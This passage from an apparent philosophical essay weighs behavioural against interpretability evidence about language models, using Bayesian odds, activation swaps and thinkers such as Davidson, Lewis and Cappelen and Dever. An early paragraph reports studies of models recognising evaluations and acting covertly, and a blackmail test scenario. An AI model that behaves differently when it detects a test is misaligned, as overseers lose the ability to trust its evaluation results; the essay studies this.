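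The evidence on native languages and most of the evidence on silent recognition concern the contents of a model's internal states. They give reason to think that a model has registered something it does not report, and a transcript alone is poor evidence of that. CHIVE and the black-square task concern the causes of a model's behaviour, and reading activations has so far added little or nothing there. The edits to "rabbit" and "reward" also concern causes, and they had some success because the researchers changed the model's state instead of only describing it.

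Finding that a model recognises a test gives developers a reason to distrust its good results, but the strength of that reason depends on whether the recognition changes what the model does. The studies that Donnelly and colleagues review disagree about this. In one, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, while in another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Opus 4.6 may have declined to blackmail the engineer because it recognised the scenario as a test, or it may have recognised the test but declined for other reasons. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the recognition without changing anything else and see whether the model still declined.

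## How should the two kinds of evidence be weighed together?

Behavioural and internal evidence sometimes support different conclusions about a model. The street-map model trained on random routes gave directions that implied impossible streets, although its activations contained a good map. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, but its circuits had computed the sum differently. Philosophers disagree about which kind of evidence should take priority, and some think internal findings should count for little.

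### Starting from what models plainly do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, and a mind much like ours. They start from ordinary observations. If someone asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it answers "Madrid", they think anyone can see that it understood the question. They then argue that correct answers are normally a sign of knowledge, that knowledge normally comes with beliefs, and so on, until they have attributed a whole mind to the model.

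They reply to people who distrust such observations that humans are extremely good at distinguishing things with minds from things without them. ELIZA is the most worrying exception, but they say it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who mistook the program for a person lost patience after four of its sentences. People have talked with modern language models for far longer, and many still judge that the models understand them.

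Cappelen and Dever treat sensible conversation as evidence of thinking, not as what thinking consists in, so Block's lookup table does not refute them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, Jones could conceivably be innocent, but that possibility doesn't make the evidence weak. A sceptic has to identify what the table lacks and show that language models lack it too.

Our supposed skill at detecting minds is the weak point. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we are really good at recognising people, and that this works because people have minds. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so our past success is no evidence that we could recognise something that converses without a mind. Similarly, a bank clerk's perfect record is no evidence that the clerk can spot a forgery if nobody has ever handed the clerk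 a forged note.

Cappelen and Dever also hold that detecting an internal representation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for the presence of a genuine mental state". To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain has a "Chomsky module", which contains the rules of grammar. Building every sentence from the rules would take too much work, so the speaker usually changes a few words in a remembered sentence. In quiet moments, the module checks the results and corrects any shortcuts that produce bad grammar. A scientist who examined the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts. Yet Cappelen and Dever say that the speaker is following the rules, because the rules shaped the shortcuts and determine which sentences are correct. The module could even be outside the speaker's head, since a linguist could make the same corrections.

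They argue that detection is not sufficient, using the example of a network that identifies animals. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates one of its neurons, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels, and the researchers supplied the label "snout". Similarly, if the neurons that fired whenever you thought of Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

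The Chomsky module shows that people can follow rules without computing with them. But whether a model reasoned or recalled depends on what happened on a particular occasion, and the scientist would be right about that, because the speaker adapted a remembered sentence. The snout example is a good objection to naming a neuron after one picture. It is a weaker objection to the swap of Texas for California, because there the label led to a prediction about the model's answer that could have failed.

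Evidence can be strong without being necessary or sufficient. Fingerprints on a knife and standing over the corpse can both be strong evidence of guilt, though neither is necessary or sufficient for it. If Cappelen and Dever accept behaviour as strong evidence of thought by this standard, they should hold internal findings to the same standard. They do allow that such findings, combined with further philosophical argument, could support conclusions about thought. That argument would have to supply a bridge principle linking the findings to thought.

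### Behaviour as a guide to the inside

Friedman and Duede take a more moderate position. They think research on a model's internals is worth doing, but they argue that researchers study internal states in too few settings to rule out rival explanations, such as that the model accepts a claim without believing it. They propose treating a language model as a participant in conversations and varying its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They also think scientists can answer many practical questions about models this way without deciding whether the models have mental states.

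They draw on a similar argument about brains from *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017), which argues that scientists should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before they look for the neurons behind it. The paper cites David Marr, a founder of computational neuroscience, who compared studying perception through neurons to studying flight through feathers. Nobody could discover flight by examining a single ostrich feather, but someone who already knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can ask useful questions about what feathers contribute.

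Their most detailed example is the weakly electric fish, which surrounds itself with an electric field and finds objects in the dark by sensing how they distort it. When two fish with the same frequency meet, each changes its frequency to avoid jamming the other. Researchers traced the brain circuit for this response from sensation to movement, and usually studied the fish by applying signals to its whole body. Researchers later tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated what signals reached their brains. This showed that fish treat whole-body signals as communication from other fish, while prey disturb only a small part of the field. When the researchers applied small, local signals, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed. Similarly, someone who traced Claude only on short factual questions would never find the features it uses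 to plan a rhyme.

Complete access to a system is not enough when researchers have no hypothesis about what it is doing, so language models are not an exception just because researchers can record everything in them. Jonas and Kording, whose study Krakauer and colleagues discuss, showed this with a simulated computer chip that ran three classic video games. They had complete access to the chip, and they disabled transistors, recorded activity and applied other standard methods of neuroscience. None of these methods came close to recovering the chip's design, which engineers already knew. The test was harsh, because the "behaviour" was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing.

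Research on mirror neurons shows the opposite danger, which is reading too much into a recording. These neurons fire when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do the same. Some scientists concluded that the watching monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that no separate behavioural experiment showed that the monkey understood anything, so the scientists had mistaken an interpretation for a result. The same objection applies to anyone who finds a direction in a language model's activations, labels it "pain" or "deception", and treats the label as a finding.

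Behaviour doesn't have to come first. It did in the Dallas experiment, where researchers started with a task that seemed to need two steps. But with the rhymes, the graph gave them a hypothesis they could then test on Haiku's poems.

Grzankowski, like Block, takes the opposing view that how a system produces its behaviour matters to whether it is intelligent. Another of Krakauer and colleagues' examples helps show when this is true. A barn owl can tell in the dark whether a sound comes from the left or the right because the sound reaches one ear slightly earlier. Signals from the two ears travel along nerve paths with different delays to a row of detectors. Each detector responds when signals from both ears arrive together, so the detector that responds indicates the direction. Gerbils solve the same problem by a different method.

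How much weight mechanistic evidence should get relative to behavioural evidence depends on which mental term is at issue. Locating a sound is an achievement, so gerbils count as doing it whatever mechanism they use. Reasoning is a way of reaching an answer, so two systems that give the same answer may differ in whether they reasoned. Understanding seems to be somewhere in between, which may be one reason people disagree so much about whether models have it.

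### An interpreter with behaviour and one with everything

How much could we learn about a mind from unlimited evidence of one kind? In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis considered versions of this question under the name "radical interpretation".

Davidson's interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. Davidson explains in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) that the evidence cannot include detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, so the interpreter must work out beliefs and meanings together. If someone says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, the words may mean that it is raining. They could also mean that the sun is shining, if the speaker is always wrong about the weather. The interpreter prefers the first reading because it makes the speaker mostly right.

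Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The interpreter must work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means.

Since Karl's behaviour is among the physical facts about him, Lewis's interpreter knows everything that Davidson's does. The difference matters when two systems would behave identically in every situation. Davidson's interpreter must treat them alike, while Lewis's could notice that one of them is looking up its answers. Davidson doesn't see this as a loss, because he thinks a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about a speaker's beliefs. But *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that Davidson's interpreter has too little data to reach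 its goal.

According to Chalmers, approaches like Lewis's have gradually replaced those restricted to behaviour. Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, since nobody could have so much information about a person. Researchers come much closer to having that much information about a language model, because they know its weights and can calculate its activations for any input. Knowing more can leave a real interpreter worse off, though never an ideal one. In the CHIVE comparison, descriptions of a model's activations made some predictions worse.

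Lewis later decided that he had posed the problem too individualistically. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he says that treating Karl alone would make sense if Karl were unique, but there are others of his kind. It is unclear what kind a language model belongs to, and this affects how we should weigh its mistakes. People who look at the hollow inside of a mask often see an ordinary face that bulges outwards. As Cappelen and Dever point out, we don't conclude that they can't see, because human vision developed in a world where most objects bulge outwards. What is normal for a language model depends on its training, so a question that seems simple to us may be abnormal for the model and mislead it in a similar way.

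### How much should one experiment change our minds?

Probability can make the weighing more precise. The numbers in this example are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a model says that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have reasoned by way of Texas, or it may have recalled the whole answer. If we think these equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. As with the brain scans, Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply the odds by

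P(evidence given reasoning) / P(evidence given recall)

The right answer is equally likely on both explanations, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Now researchers replace the state for Texas with the one for California. If the model reasoned, suppose the chance that it now says "Sacramento" is 0.8, since the researchers may have missed part of the state. If it recalled the answer, suppose the chance is 0.05. When the swap succeeds,

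odds after = 1 × 0.8 / 0.05 = 16

The odds are now 16 to 1 for reasoning, which is a probability of about 94%. If the swap had failed, the fraction would have been 0.2/0.95, and the odds would have been nearly 5 to 1 for recall.

The figure of 0.05 does most of the work, and researchers have to earn it with controls. If the state for California already contained part of the answer "Sacramento", the swap could succeed without any reasoning. With a chance of 0.4 in place of 0.05, the odds would be only 2 to 1. Selective reporting has a similar effect. If researchers made ten independent attempts and told us only that at least one had worked, the chance of this under recall would be

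1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Under reasoning it would be almost 1, so the odds would be about 2.5 to 1.

A new behavioural test can also change the odds. Researchers could invent a town, tell the model that it is in Oregon, and ask for the capital of its state. A model that can combine facts might answer "Salem" with probability 0.75, while one that can only recall whole answers might guess it with probability 0.05. That answer would then favour the ability to combine facts by 15 to 1, almost as strongly as the swap favoured reasoning.

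But a model that can combine facts may still have memorised an answer as common as Austin, so passing this test doesn't show that it combined facts about Dallas. Suppose that even models that recalled "Austin" would pass the new test half the time. The odds that the model reasoned about Dallas then rise only to 0.75/0.5, or 1.5 to 1. In this example, behaviour is good evidence of an ability, but the intervention is better evidence of how the model reached a particular answer.

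Multiplying the results of related tests as if they were independent overstates the evidence. If the same swap works again when researchers reword the question, the second success adds little, because whatever could have made the first succeed by accident would probably do so again. After one success, the chance of another might be 0.95 under reasoning and 0.9 under recall, which would raise the odds from 16 to 1 to only about 17 to 1, rather than to 256 to 1 (16 × 16). A different kind of test adds more, because it is less likely to go wrong for the same reason.

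### What if we knew the mechanism for certain?

Even if we knew for certain that the model formed a state for Texas and used it to find Austin, whether this was reasoning would still depend on a theory of reasoning. One theory might require only that a system form and use intermediate results. A second might also require a method that carries over widely to new cases, and a third might require a body and lasting goals.

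| Theory | Confidence in the theory | Probability of reasoning if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Wide transfer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Body and goals | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.525, so this person knows exactly how the model got its answer but is still almost evenly divided about whether it reasoned. Further study of the same mechanism would not help, because the remaining doubt is mostly about which theory is right.

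The experiment was still worth doing. If all three theories agree that pure recall is not reasoning, the probability of reasoning was 0.5 × 0.525, or about 0.26, before the swap, when the two mechanisms were equally likely. After the swap, it was 16/17 × 0.525, or about 0.49. Certainty about the mechanism would add only another 0.03, bringing it to 0.525. But someone who is sure of the first theory could go from 0.45 to 0.9.

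If the three theories use "reasoning" for different things, they answer different questions, and the sum of the products, 0.525, is not the probability of anything. It is then better to report what follows from each theory separately. Our confidence in a theory can also change. Chalmers expects AI to provide a good testing ground for theories of what gives mental states their content. If a theory implies that a task requires a certain mechanism, a model that does the task without that mechanism counts against the theory.

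### Is it easier to defeat a claim than to confirm it?

Showing that a system isn't thinking can seem easier than showing that it is. We need a principle about what is enough for thinking to show that it is, but we can show that it isn't by finding one thing that thinking requires and the system lacks. People who disagree about what is enough may still agree about one requirement. Undercutting evidence, such as the discovery of the test questions in a model's training text, requires even fewer assumptions about thinking.

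This is right about undercutting, and about requirements that nearly everyone accepts, but it fails as a general rule. "Everything with this mechanism reasons" and "everything that reasons has this mechanism" are both claims about all possible systems, and neither is weaker than the other. Grzankowski and colleagues say that cognitive science is too young for us to often be confident about what a mental capacity requires. They discuss the argument that a system can understand language only if it learned by modelling what speakers think. Its defenders have to show both that this is a requirement and that language models don't meet it. Models may well meet it, since developers train them to produce answers that people prefer.

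Cappelen and Dever invent a case that tests the rule well. Clever Mathematician starts a proof at the blackboard and watches the audience. If their eyes light up as he begins to draw a line touching a circle, he finishes it. He proves small results this way and combines them to prove large ones. Suppose investigators discover that he does it all by reading faces. The same discovery about Clever Hans defeated the claim that the horse could do arithmetic. But unlike Hans, who could do very little, this man can prove theorems, and Cappelen and Dever conclude that he is a mathematician with an unusual method.

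Their verdict is debatable, because the audience may be supplying the mathematics. One could test this by giving him an audience that doesn't know the subject, much as investigators did with the horse Clever Hans. But even if he is reading faces, concluding that he isn't doing mathematics depends on a premise about what mathematics requires, and that premise is as disputable as one about what would be enough for it.

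Cappelen and Dever suggest checking any proposed requirement against the whole range of people. If understanding a method required being able to explain it, most people would not understand the grammar of their own language. This check can show that a requirement is too strict, but not that it is correct, because all people might share a feature that thinking doesn't need.

### Putting the evidence together

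The arguments on both sides suggest using behavioural and internal evidence in turn. Suppose a model correctly answers that 138 days after a Tuesday is a Sunday, and someone claims that it reasoned.

1. **State the rival processes.** The model may have divided 138 by 7 and used the remainder, 5. It may have counted forward in smaller steps, or it may have recalled the answer from a similar text.

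2. **Find where they differ in behaviour.** Recall should work best for popular numbers such as 100. Counting should produce more mistakes as the gap grows. A model that uses remainders should do about as well with 138 as with 100.

3. **Intervene.** Researchers look for a state that carries the remainder and replace it with the state from a question about 94 days, which leaves a remainder of 3. The answer should become Friday. As a control, they use the state from a question about 47 days, which also leaves 5, and the answer should still be Sunday. They should also claim no more than the experiment supports. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests less often after researchers change its activations. This shows an effect in the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the model's only mechanism for refusing.

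4. **Check new cases.** The swap should work for numbers and wordings that the researchers didn't use to find the state. They could also ask which month it will be in 50 months, which needs a remainder after division by 12. If the model fails, its method may work only for weeks.

5. **Name the bridge principle.** Here it is that reaching an answer by forming and using an intermediate result is reasoning. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires lasting goals can accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion.
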